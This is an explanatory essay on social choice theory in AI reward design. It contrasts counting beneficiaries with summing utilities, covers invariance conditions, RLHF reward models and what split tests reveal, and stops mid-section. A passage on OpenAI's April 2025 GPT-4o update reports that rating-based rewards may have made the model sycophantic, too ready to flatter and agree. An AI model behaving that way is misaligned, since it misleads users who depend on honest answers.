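# Counting Beneficiaries or Summing Benefits: The Information Each Rule Needs in AI Reward Design

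## Two ways to score an AI output for many users

Companies train AI assistants to increase a number called a reward. One assistant serves many people who often want different things, so the reward's designer has to decide how to combine their interests into a single number. The designer can count the people an output makes better off, or add up how much better or worse off it makes each person. Economists and philosophers compared rules of this kind long before there were AI systems to train, in a field called social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences or welfare into one collective ranking.

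Suppose a developer must choose between its assistant's current output, X, and a new one, Y. An output can be a single response or a policy, meaning the assistant's way of responding to every request. The choice affects three users, and the numbers below represent how good each output is for each of them.

| | X | Y | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Cara | 9 | 4 | −5 |
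| **Total** | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Cara, all numbers divided by ten | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| **Total with Cara's new numbers** | 6.9 | 8.4 | +1.5 |

Counting favours Y by two to one. Summing rejects it, because Cara loses more than Ana and Ben gain together.

Dividing Cara's numbers by ten changes neither her preference for X nor her choices between gambles. For example, if she can have either a coin flip between X and Y or a third output worth 7 on the first scale, she takes the third output on both scales. The flip averages 6.5 against 7 on the first scale, and 0.65 against 0.7 on the second. The count also stays the same, but the total gain goes from −3 to +1.5, so the sum now favours Y. The developer's decision under the sum therefore depends on the choice of scale, which Cara's preferences cannot settle.

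If Cara's original numbers are multiplied by k, the total gain from Y is 2 − 5k, which is positive when k is below 0.4. Assuming that Ana and Ben already share a scale, the developer only needs to know whether one of Cara's original points is worth more or less than 0.4 of one of theirs, not the exact scale. Asking Cara about her own preferences cannot reveal this, because it depends on how she compares with other people.

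### What the numbers mean

A user's utility for an output is a number that represents how good the output is for her. The number need not measure a feeling, and how much information it carries depends on what the designer takes it to measure.

Ordinal information covers only which of two outputs is better for a user, so Ana's 4 and 5 could as well be 4 and 500. Cardinal information also covers how the sizes of one user's gains and losses compare. Its standard source is choices between gambles. If Cara is indifferent between some output and a coin flip between X and Y, that output is halfway between X and Y for her. Dividing all her numbers by ten keeps it halfway, so the division lost no information about her.

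Comparing people takes something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several sorts of comparison, two of which matter for the table. "Cara is better off than Ana under X" compares levels. "Cara's loss from Y is five times Ana's gain" compares units, the sizes of changes. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose impossibility theorem shaped the modern field, took neither to be meaningful between persons. A rule that adds up utilities needs the second and can do without the first. Add 100 to both of Cara's numbers and she appears far better off than anyone else, yet her loss is still 5 and the total gain is still −3. What the summing rule requires is a common unit, a scale on which one point is the same amount of benefit for every user. (Social choice theorists make this precise with invariance conditions, which require a ranking to survive any rewriting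 of the utilities that loses no real information.)

The size of a benefit can matter even with a single user. Suppose Ana asks her assistant for recipes and for help with her tax return, and one policy gives better recipes while another gives better tax advice. Knowing which response she prefers for each request isn't enough to tell which policy she prefers, since that depends on how much each kind of request matters to her. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) bases a proof on the fact that two people can agree on the better response to every prompt and still rank whole policies differently, because they weigh the prompts differently. So even a counting rule can require cardinal information if the developer knows which responses users prefer but wants to count how many users prefer each policy. The developer could avoid this by asking Ana directly which policy she prefers, but she would have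 to try both.

### Two ways to count

Beneficiaries can be counted in two ways, a choice the table doesn't show because it has only one new output. Pairwise counting compares each pair of outputs separately and ranks Y above X when more users are better off with Y than with X. Baseline counting scores every output by how many users it makes better off than they would be under one fixed reference outcome.

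With X as the reference, Y scores 2. Another output, Z, is worth 6 to Ana, 4 to Ben and 3 to Cara. It also scores 2, since Ana and Ben gain over X and Cara loses, so baseline counting ties Y and Z. Pairwise counting ranks Z above Y by two to one, because Ana and Ben prefer Z to Y. Baseline counting requires users to compare each output only with X, whereas pairwise counting requires them to compare every pair being ranked. Under baseline counting, the designer chooses the reference outcome, and a different reference can produce different scores.

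Developers already collect something close to both. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company tests a promising new model on a small number of users and looks at aggregate figures such as side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The new model's win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons it wins, is a pairwise count. A tally of thumbs-up ratings is closer to a baseline count, except that each user sets her own baseline and nobody records it. Both figures count responses rather than people, so users who rate more often have more influence on the results unless the developer corrects for it.

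Developers can use such ratings in the reward as well as in testing. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It later judged that this and several other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode is weak evidence about counting itself, but it does show that developers face the choice of what to count in practice.

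### From users' choices to a reward

Developers can collect people's choices, but they are not given people's utilities. The established way to turn choices into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to score well on that reward model.

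The preferences usually come from comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This person is often a paid annotator standing in for the users, and sometimes a user of the finished product. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. He notes that the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before fitting the reward model, which discarded the information about strength.

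The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that gives each response a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

$$P(Y \text{ chosen over } X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(Y) - r(X))}}$$

When the scores are equal, the probability of choosing Y is one half. It rises to about 73 percent when Y leads by one point and about 88 percent when Y leads by two. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

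Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. The penalty is about 0.31 if that probability was 73 percent and about 1.31 if it was 27 percent. Minimizing the total penalty over many comparisons raises the scores of responses that people tend to choose.

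In the last step the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the objective penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it, the result has a simple form:

$$\text{new probability of } Y \;\propto\; \text{old probability of } Y \times e^{\beta r(Y)}$$

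Here β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

### One score for people who disagree

This procedure pools everyone's choices and fits one score to the pool, without distinguishing between Ana, Ben and Cara. Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumes annotators are interchangeable and that conflicts between their answers are noise around a shared truth. For many tasks this is reasonable. If three people check whether a summary matches an article and one disagrees with the others, that person has probably made a mistake, and pooling the answers helps. But Cara has not made a mistake, because X really is better for her, and a single score for Y cannot be right for both her and Ana. The fitted score has to strike some balance between them, so the developer is aggregating preferences, whether or not anyone intended to.

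The balance is easy to work out here. Suppose each of the three compares X and Y once and simply picks the output that is better for her or him. Y gets two choices out of three. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces that share when r(Y) exceeds r(X) by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. This looks like an amount of benefit, but it only encodes the two-to-one split. It comes out the same whether Cara's loss is 5 or 0.5. (With more than two outputs the fitted scores follow an old voting method, the Borda rule, under idealized conditions.)

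Training can then greatly widen the split. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give X or Y, and β is 1, the ideal result of training is odds of two to one for Y. At β = 5 the odds are 32 to 1, so the assistant gives Y about 97 percent of the time. Cara, one of the three voters, gets her preferred output about 3 percent of the time.

The outcome also depends on who does the comparing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors, where the assistant optimizes an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences. If Cara had supplied three comparisons and Ana and Ben one each, X would have won by three to two. Developers often cannot tell from ordinary preference data whether people disagree, because they need several people's answers to the same prompt. *Cultivating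 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts.

Some researchers prefer to state the aggregation rule openly, and they tend to choose a sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a utility function and maximizes a weighted sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims for a reward that adds up users' utilities. Stating the rule is an improvement, but it doesn't set the scale of each person's utilities. A weight on Cara has the same effect on the sum as the factor k, so dividing her utilities by ten and multiplying her weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point until somebody has fixed the units.

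Under either rule, a designer must first decide whose interests to consider. Counting also requires each person's verdict, either on the pair being compared or against the reference outcome, and some reason to think the verdict tracks what is better for that person. Summing further requires the sizes of the gains and losses in a common unit. Halpern and colleagues observe that maximizing total welfare would be straightforward if developers knew everyone's utilities, but in practice developers see only comparisons. For the three users here, those comparisons are Y, Y and X whether k is above or below 0.4.

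## Which facts about welfare each rule uses

Multiplying Cara's utilities by k can reverse the ranking by sum but not the ranking by count. We can test any rule the same way, by rewriting the users' utilities without changing any real fact about the users and checking whether the ranking of outputs stays the same. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the framework for this test in 1970, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what several versions of it imply.

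### Rules that take utilities and return a ranking

Arrow's rules took only each person's ranking of the options, while Sen let a rule take each person's whole utility function. Here $u_i(X)$ is how good output X is for user i, and u is the collection of utility functions, one per user. A social welfare functional is a rule F that takes any such collection and returns a ranking of the outputs, F(u). The utilities of Ana, Ben and Cara are a small example of u, and counting and summing are two choices of F.

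Numbers have many features that have nothing to do with welfare. Ben's 2 is even, for instance, and a badly designed F could respond to that. An invariance condition prevents this. It lists the ways of rewriting utilities that lose no real information, and requires F(v) = F(u) whenever v is such a rewriting of u. Four conditions matter here:

- $v_i = \varphi_i(u_i)$, with a separate increasing function for each user. Only ordinal information is real.
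- $v_i = a_i + b_i u_i$, with separate constants for each user and every $b_i$ positive. These are called affine transformations. Cardinal information is now real too, but there is no common unit.
- $v_i = a_i + b u_i$, with one positive b for everyone. Gains and losses compare across users, but levels do not.
- $v_i = \varphi(u_i)$, with one increasing function for everyone. Levels compare across users, but the sizes of gains do not compare, even for a single user.

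A condition that allows more rewritings leaves a rule with fewer facts to use. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, explain this through the statements that stay true under every permitted rewriting. "Cara is better off with X than with Y" stays true under all four conditions, but "Cara with X is better off than Ana with Y" does so only under the shared increasing function. With three users, two outputs and no ties, a rule can distinguish 8 situations under separate increasing functions, because each user prefers one output or the other, and 720 under one shared function, because there are 720 ways to order the six combinations of a user and an output.

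A designer can't use the framework to determine which condition is correct. D'Aspremont and Gevers stress that somebody must first choose which utilities to treat as comparable, and that others may disagree with the choice. Preferences alone support only the first two conditions on the list. The economist Myles, quoted in Argenziano and Gilboa's *Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), writes that going beyond those two takes an "increasing degree of pure faith that the procedure is justified".

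### What the count and the sum survive

Pairwise counting ranks Y above X when more users have $u_i(Y) > u_i(X)$ than have the reverse. If $\varphi_i$ is increasing, then $\varphi_i(u_i(Y)) > \varphi_i(u_i(X))$ exactly when $u_i(Y) > u_i(X)$. Applying $\varphi_i$ to each user's welfare therefore leaves both counts unchanged. The proof requires only that each function is increasing, so every user can have a different one.

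Sen's definition covers only rules that always return a ranking, and pairwise counting sometimes produces a cycle instead. The proof still holds because it concerns each pair of outputs separately. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, argues that requiring a ranking is too strict anyway, since a planner who cares only about welfare need not maximize a preference ordering.

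For the sum, write $g_i = u_i(Y) - u_i(X)$ for user i's gain from Y. After an affine rewriting, the total gain is

$$\sum_i \big[(a_i + b_i u_i(Y)) - (a_i + b_i u_i(X))\big] = \sum_i b_i g_i$$

The constants $a_i$ cancel. If everyone has the same b, the total is b times the original total, so its sign and the ranking don't change.

The ranking can flip whenever two users have different constants, as it did when only Cara's numbers were divided by ten. For example, it flips if the user with the larger constant gains 1, the other loses slightly more than 1, and everyone else is indifferent.

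Curved functions do not help. Let Ana rise from s to s + d while Cara falls from t + d to t. The sum ties the two outputs, so if its rankings are to survive a rewriting, the rewritten gain and loss must also be equal:

$$\varphi_{Ana}(s+d) - \varphi_{Ana}(s) = \varphi_{Cara}(t+d) - \varphi_{Cara}(t)$$

This has to hold for all s, t and d, so a step of size d must have the same size for both users after the transformation, wherever on the scale it starts. The only increasing functions that meet this requirement are straight lines with a shared slope, which have the form $a_i + b u_i$ again. These are therefore the only transformations that preserve the ranking by sum.

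Applying the same curved function to everyone's utility can change which option has the larger sum. Replacing each utility u in the original example with −1/u, which is increasing for positive numbers, preserves every comparison of levels, including those between users. But the totals become about −0.86 for X and −0.78 for Y, so Y now has the larger total instead of X.

Because the $a_i$ cancel, a sum also needs no facts about who is better off than whom. Critics have long objected that the sum takes no account of how utility is distributed. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this feature is already built into the condition with separate $a_i$ and a shared b. A designer who wants to prioritize badly off users must know who they are, and that information is meaningless under the condition.

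### Cardinal information without a common unit

d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the ranking of any two outputs depends only on users' utilities for those two, no rule between counting and summing can use the sizes of each user's own gains without comparing them across users. Each user then has only two numbers, and an affine rewriting can turn any pair into any other pair in the same order. For example, Cara's 9 and 4 become 100 and 1 if b is 19.8 and a is −78.2. So if separate affine rewritings don't change a rule's ranking, separate increasing ones don't either, and the rule can use only each user's order. Learning Cara's scale from her choices between gambles therefore doesn't help the designer here without a common unit.

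The product rule, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, adds a third outcome, a fixed reference R, and multiplies together the users' gains over it. Suppose R is having no assistant and is worth 0 to each of the three users. The product is 4 × 2 × 9 = 72 for X and 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 for Y, so X wins. Dividing Cara's numbers by ten gives 7.2 and 6, so X still wins. In general, the $a_i$ cancel inside each gain, and each $b_i$ multiplies both products by the same amount. The rule depends only on unitless ratios within each user's scale. For example, Cara gains 4/9 as much over R from Y as from X.

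But the product rule needs more than each user's order of the outputs. If X were worth 5 to Cara instead of 9, her order would be the same, but the product for X would fall to 40 and Y would win. The rule also depends on R. If R were worth 3 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Cara, Y would win by 8 to 7. As d'Aspremont and Gevers define it, the rule ranks only outputs that leave every user better off than R, which a developer with millions of users could rarely guarantee.

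The minimum rule uses only the welfare of the worst-off user. In the example this is Ben, who has 2 under X and 3 under Y, so the rule picks Y. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's welfare cannot change who is worst off or which minimum is higher, but changing one user's $a_i$ can. Subtracting 100 from Cara's numbers makes her the worst off, with −91 under X and −96 under Y, and the rule switches to X.

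| Rule | Y ranks above X when | Rewritings it survives | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise counting | more users gain from Y than lose | $\varphi_i(u_i)$ | each user's order of the outputs |
| Product | Y has the larger product of $u_i - u_i(R)$ | $a_i + b_i u_i$ | a zero point for each user, and ratios of her own gains over it |
| Sum | Y has the larger sum of $u_i$ | $a_i + b u_i$ | sizes of gains and losses in a common unit |
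| Minimum | Y has the larger minimum of $u_i$ | $\varphi(u_i)$ | who is worst off, and how well off |

The sum and minimum rules each need some facts that the other doesn't. The minimum rule requires only an order of welfare levels, with no measurement of sizes. d'Aspremont and Gevers don't accept this as an argument for a refined version of the rule, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. They think that once a planner can compare people at all, the apparent reduction in the information needed isn't real. Their remark doesn't apply to pairwise counting, which doesn't compare people with each other.

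They also show that a common zero point cannot replace a common unit if the zero can move. If the permitted rewritings are $a + b_i u_i$, with a shared $a$ and separate $b_i$, we can add 1 to everyone's utilities, multiply Cara's by ten, subtract 1 from everyone's, and divide Cara's by ten. Ana's and Ben's utilities are unchanged, but Cara's have risen by 0.9. These permitted steps have moved her zero away from theirs, so the condition allows everything that fully separate affine rewritings allow. The product rule avoids this problem because its zero is an outcome, R. The utility assigned to R changes with the rest of each user's numbers, and R need not leave Ana and Cara equally well off.

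### Three counts that need different facts

Counting beneficiaries could mean three things. One is pairwise counting, which uses how each user ranks the two outputs being compared, as the proof showed.

The same proof covers baseline counting, where Y's score is the number of users with $u_i(Y) > u_i(R)$, if the rewriting applies to both R and Y. But baseline counting needs fewer answers. For ten new outputs, each user answers ten questions, while pairwise counting can require as many as 45, one for every pair.

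The developer could instead count the users who are above one shared standard of adequacy, θ, meaning those with $u_i(Y) > \theta$. If θ is 2.5, Ana and Cara are above it under X and all three users are above it under Y, so Y wins by three to two. If θ is 8, X wins by one to none. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten, with θ at 2.5, puts all three users above the standard under both outputs, so the count is tied. Y's original win depended on Ben being below a level under X that Ana was above, and therefore on Ana being better off than Ben. This count therefore requires level comparability. It doesn't require a common unit, because how far anyone is above or below the standard doesn't matter. With θ at 2.5, Cara's fall from 9 to 4 doesn't affect the score.

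These counts are easy to confuse because the same data can fit more than one of them. Suppose a developer asks users to rate responses out of ten and counts the ratings above 7. If the developer takes a 7 to mean the same level of benefit for everyone, she is counting against a shared standard and so comparing Ana's welfare with Cara's. If she takes a 7 to mark only the point at which each user is satisfied by their own standards, she is making no such comparison.

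The shared-standard count raises a difficulty for the method itself. If the developer divides everyone's utilities by ten but leaves θ at 2.5, nobody is above the standard under any output. The count therefore fails the condition with one shared increasing function, which is supposed to be the condition for rules that compare levels. The obvious response is to divide θ by ten as well. Some critics of the invariance conditions think this response undermines the usual case for them.

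### Does a scale force the condition?

*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) sets out the legal scholar Matthew Adler's version of the usual argument that a rule's rankings should not depend on the unit of welfare. Suppose that one util equals k shmutils. The two scales record the same facts, just as miles and kilometres do. If a rule ranked X above Y in utils but Y above X in shmutils, a planner would have to find the correct unit of welfare before choosing between them, and no unit is correct.

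Doubling every utility can mean either that the designer has halved the unit or that everyone has become twice as well off. The critics agree that the choice of unit shouldn't matter, but Sen observed in 1977 that the invariance conditions do not distinguish these two cases. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives a two-person example in which the difference matters. The rule in the example adds up utilities if both people reach a minimum acceptable level under both options. Otherwise, it picks the option that is better for whoever is worse off.

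| Situation | X | Y | Minimum acceptable level | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 25 | X, by 110 to 100 |
| Everyone is half as well off | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | 25 | Y, by 25 to 20 |
| The same, in units half the size | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 50 | Y, by 50 to 40 |

The top and bottom rows contain the same utilities but different choices. Sen's framework doesn't allow this, because F takes only the utilities as input, but the rule is not strange. Morreau and Weymark suggest reading the utilities as life expectancies, first in years and then in half-years. Lives of 40 and 70 years are twice as long as lives of 40 and 70 half-years, so a planner may reasonably treat them differently.

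They fix this by letting F take the scale as well as the utilities, so that the planner restates the minimum level when the unit changes. Nebel prefers to put an amount of welfare into the rule instead of a bare number. A standard of 25 utils is the same as a standard of 50 half-utils, so the choice of unit makes no difference. He compares this to a tree that doubles in height every year. The formula for its growth has to include a year, but that doesn't make the year a privileged unit of time.

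In Morreau and Weymark's framework, once the planner has specified which changes of scale leave the welfare information unchanged, the planner's ranking on one scale determines the ranking on every equivalent scale. Nebel objects that they need a different ranking function for each scale and so give up on a single rule, but the disagreement looks smaller than this objection suggests because the rankings are linked.

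*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023), a later paper, defines rules directly on levels of welfare instead of on numbers. One of these rules ranks outcomes by how many people are above a fixed level, and breaks ties in favour of the worst off. It fails the condition with one shared increasing function, for the same reason that the count with θ did. But it requires only the ordinal fact of who is above the level. Nebel compares it to a collector who wants only rocks above a certain point on the Mohs scale of hardness. The scale is ordinal, and the collector isn't assuming otherwise. Another of Nebel's rules sets a separate level for each person and counts the people above their own. It fails the condition with separate increasing functions, although it doesn't compare welfare between people.

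Nebel grants that a rule with a special level is less simple than one without, and other things being equal he prefers a theory that satisfies the general principle behind the conditions. But he denies that this settles the matter. Even the mildest condition he discusses, which allows only multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number, excludes giving special priority to people below a fixed positive level. He thinks such views deserve an argument on their merits.

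### What is left of the contrast

The critics are right that when a developer can observe only each user's order, or only levels, it doesn't follow that every acceptable rule must satisfy the matching invariance condition. A developer who cannot compare sizes of benefit has options besides pairwise counting, such as counting against each user's own standard. The critique also weakens theorems that assume an invariance condition, including Sen's version of Arrow's theorem and the theorems that single out the sum.

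The two proofs do not depend on that inference. Pairwise counting gives the same answer for every set of utilities that matches the users' orders, so a developer who knows only the orders can compute it. The plain sum gives different answers for two utility functions that describe Cara's preferences, including those between gambles, equally well, so a developer who knows only those preferences cannot compute it. Nebel says the sum needs no special constant because it just adds quantities of welfare, but he also holds that only quantities of the same kind can be added. Adding Ana's gain to Cara's loss presupposes a common unit.

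A developer could try to avoid this by writing the conversion rates into the rule, as weights on users' utilities that change whenever a user's unit changes. The resulting ranking stays the same under separate affine transformations of each user's utilities, and it implies nothing about how Cara's welfare compares with Ana's. But the developer still needs a weight for Cara, and now has to choose that number instead of discovering it. Morreau and Weymark accept the general point that the interpretation of a scale adds information that people's preferences do not contain, and they credit this information with allowing them to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

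Counting beneficiaries doesn't require a conversion rate between users. It gives each user's verdict a weight of one, which is also a choice, but a developer can defend that choice even when the sizes of the benefits are known. Similarly, Nebel points out that someone who believes welfare is fully comparable can still accept invariance conditions on the grounds that the comparisons are morally irrelevant.

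## What it takes to know who is better off

To give each person's verdict a weight of one, a developer must know whether that person is better off with Y than with X. A thumbs-up from Ana on Y isn't enough to show this, because she might have liked X even more.

Counting beneficiaries requires knowing both outcomes for the same person, but summing benefits does not. The total gain from Y is the total under Y minus the total under X, so a designer can estimate the two totals from separate but similar groups of users.

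### What goes into a verdict

The developer has to keep the reference outcome fixed because baseline scores depend on it. Suppose ten updates each slow the assistant by a tenth of a second, too little for anyone to notice. If users compare each version only with the one before, the developer counts no losers, even though everyone may be worse off with the tenth version than with the original.

Some users will be indifferent, so the developer also needs a rule for ties. Suppose 30 of 100 users are better off with Y than with X, 25 are worse off, and 45 are equally well off. *Is the treatment beneficial?* (Dey and Dasgupta, 2026) separates the probability that a treatment is beneficial, which includes ties and is 75 percent here, from the probability that it is strictly beneficial, which is 30 percent. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes three ways to handle a tie in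 clinical trials that compare patients in pairs: count it as a loss, count it as half a win, or discard it. These give Y a score of 30, 52.5 or about 54.5 percent, so Y passes a 50 percent threshold unless ties count as losses.

Pairwise counting compares the number of users who gain with the number who lose, so ties don't affect the result and Y wins by 30 to 25. Ties matter more for baseline counting. If one output helps 30 users and leaves 70 as they were, while another helps 40 and hurts 60, counting only beneficiaries favours the second output by 40 to 30, but giving half credit for ties favours the first by 65 to 40.

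A developer might also want to ignore very small changes. If it ignores changes of less than two points in the original example, Ana's and Ben's gains of 1 no longer count, Cara's loss of 5 does, and X wins. If we divide Cara's numbers by ten, her loss is 0.5 and nobody's change counts. A threshold in points therefore requires a common unit, which counting alone does not. The developer can instead let each user say whether the difference matters to her. This requires no common unit, although users may disagree about what matters.

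### What a split test can show

Developers often compare versions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one version. Suppose 60 percent of the users who get the new version, Y, are satisfied, compared with 50 percent of those who get the old version, X, and both groups are large enough to ignore sampling error. The average gain is 10 percentage points, but nobody has used both versions, so the test doesn't show how many people Y makes better off.

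To see what it does show, let $p_1$ be the share satisfied with Y, $p_0$ the share satisfied with X, and b the share who would be satisfied with both. Every user belongs in one of four cells:

| | Satisfied with Y | Not satisfied with Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied with X** | $b$ | $p_0 - b$ (worse off with Y) |
| **Not satisfied with X** | $p_1 - b$ (better off with Y) | $1 - p_0 - p_1 + b$ |

The test gives $p_1$ and $p_0$ but not b. No cell can be negative, so b is at most the smaller of $p_0$ and $p_1$, and at least the larger of 0 and $p_0 + p_1 - 1$. Subtracting these limits from $p_1$ gives the range for the share who benefit:

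$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; \text{share better off} \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

*Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* (Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander, 2025) gives the same bounds for medical trials. In the example, any value of b from 10 to 50 percent fits the data, so enrolling more users cannot narrow the range. Y helps 10 percent of users and hurts nobody if b is 50 percent, but it helps 50 percent and hurts 40 percent if b is 10 percent.

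Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example in which the click rate is 50% under either version. Switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make half the users start clicking and the other half stop. He argues that we therefore cannot call a change harmless just because it has no average effect.

The split test does determine the net count, because b cancels:

$$(p_1 - b) - (p_0 - b) = p_1 - p_0$$

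Gainers outnumber losers by 10 percent of users whatever b is, so pairwise counting ranks Y above X. If satisfaction is worth the same to everyone, every gain and loss is the same size, so summing benefits also ranks Y above X.

Baseline counting needs more information, because it depends on the number of users who gain and not just the net count. If a third version, Z, satisfies 55 percent of users, then between 5 and 50 percent of users are better off with Z than with X. The range for Y is 10 to 50 percent. The developer therefore cannot tell whether Y or Z has more beneficiaries, even though Y satisfies more users.

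### Narrowing the range

An assumption about how the two outcomes are related can narrow the range. If Y hurts nobody, exactly 10 percent of users benefit. If satisfaction with X is independent of satisfaction with Y, the share who benefit is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues think independence is almost always unrealistic. Someone who is easy to please will probably like both versions, which makes b larger than under independence and puts the share who benefit between 10 and 30 percent.

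One proposal is to vary the assumed strength of the association between liking X and liking Y to see how much the answer changes. For instance, if the odds of liking Y are six times as high among users who like X as among those who don't, 20 percent of users benefit. We can't tell from the split test whether six is the right number.

The developer can also use what it knows about its users. Suppose half are beginners, of whom 90 percent are satisfied with Y and 40 percent with X. The other half are experts, of whom 30 percent are satisfied with Y and 60 percent with X. The overall figures are still 60 percent for Y and 50 percent for X, but at least 30 percent of experts, or 15 percent of all users, must be worse off with Y. Applying the bounds to each group and averaging puts the share of users who benefit from Y between 25 and 45 percent, and the share who lose between 15 and 35 percent.

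Kallus applies this method to data on job counselling for unemployed people in France, with finding work within six months as the outcome. Moving from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The data were consistent with nobody being harmed until the analysis included participants' characteristics, which raised the lower bound on the share harmed above zero even though they were not very informative. In general, the data determine the exact share harmed only if, within almost every group, everyone has the same outcome under at least one option. Even then, the developer may not know which individuals lose.

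*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) questions whether these shares should influence decisions. It argues that choosing treatments by their average results maximizes the number of recoveries, and that it is far from clear how probabilities of individual benefit and harm would help. With yes-or-no outcomes, pairwise counting leads to the same choices, because the net count and the average agree. The shares matter to a developer who gives losses more weight than gains, or who uses baseline counting.

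*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts two definitions of harm. On the interventionist definition, Y harms experts because experts as a group do worse with it than with X. On the counterfactual definition, Y harms any individual who would have done better with X. A split test can establish the first kind of harm directly, but it can usually only bound how common the second kind is.

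### When a user's outcome is partly chance

The bounds assume that each user has one definite outcome under each version. But an assistant can give different responses to the same prompt, so a user's satisfaction may depend partly on luck. Suppose every user has a 60 percent chance of being satisfied with Y and a 50 percent chance with X. The split test gives the same figures as before, yet Y improves everyone's chances. If the developer counts people whose chance of satisfaction rises, those figures are consistent with any share of beneficiaries from 10 to 100 percent.

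If the developer still counts individual outcomes, each of these users sometimes loses from the switch. When the luck under X is independent of the luck under Y, the chance that X would have satisfied a given user and Y would not is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) finds that the probability of this kind of harm is positive for almost everyone, including people whose chances the treatment improves. A "no harm" standard that makes sense for fixed outcomes would therefore rule out almost every treatment. For an assistant that answers many requests, it makes more sense to ask whether each user is better off with the policy as a whole.

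### Three levels are enough to lose the net count

With more than two levels of satisfaction, the split test no longer determines even the net count. Let both versions give one third of users each of the scores 1, 2 and 3. Two of the patterns that could produce this are:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Users with score 1 under X | rise to 2 | rise to 3 |
| Users with score 2 under X | rise to 3 | fall to 1 |
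| Users with score 3 under X | fall to 1 | fall to 2 |
| **Share who gain from Y** | two thirds | one third |
| **Share who lose from Y** | one third | two thirds |
| **Average change in score** | 0 | 0 |

Pairwise counting picks Y in the first pattern and X in the second, but the split test gives the same results in both, and would give them even if Y changed nothing for anyone. Lu, Zhang and Ding (2019) prove in *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* that the net count depends on how individuals' outcomes under the two options pair up whenever there are three or more outcome levels. Their formula for three levels puts the net count here between minus one third and plus one third, so the two patterns are the extremes.

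The sum avoids the problem because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages, however the scores pair up. But it requires a common unit that fixes the sizes of the steps between scores. Mandel and Rodan (2026) warn in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* that the numbers researchers assign to ordered categories are often arbitrary. An effect can look large under one set of numbers and vanish under another.

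The step sizes don't matter if Y puts at least as many users at 2 or above as X does, and at least as many at 3, because Y's total is then at least as high for any increasing set of scores that everyone shares. If Y puts more users at 3 than X does but also more at 1, the developer has to decide how the step from 1 to 2 compares with the step from 2 to 3.

Assumptions about how a person's outcomes under the two options are associated help less when outcomes have more than two levels than when they are yes-or-no. Lu and colleagues suggest using the net count under independence as a lower bound, since one person's two outcomes are unlikely to be negatively associated. Mandel and Rodan show that similar bounds can fail even when people who do better under one option tend to do better under the other. In their three-level example, 14 percent of people gain, less than the 15.6 percent that independence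 implies. They identify a condition that would make the independence bounds valid, but consider it too strong for many settings.

Dey and Dasgupta instead fit a statistical model in which a continuous hidden score lies behind each category. They describe the bounds as often too wide to be useful, and their model gives narrower ranges. But the analyst must supply the correlation between a person's two hidden scores, because it cannot be estimated from the data. They acknowledge that the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions and not from more information.

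### Comparing one user's rating with another's

A developer with split-test ratings might try to recover a count by repeatedly pairing a random rating of Y with a random rating of X from the other group and checking which is higher. The result looks like a win rate, but each comparison involves two different people.

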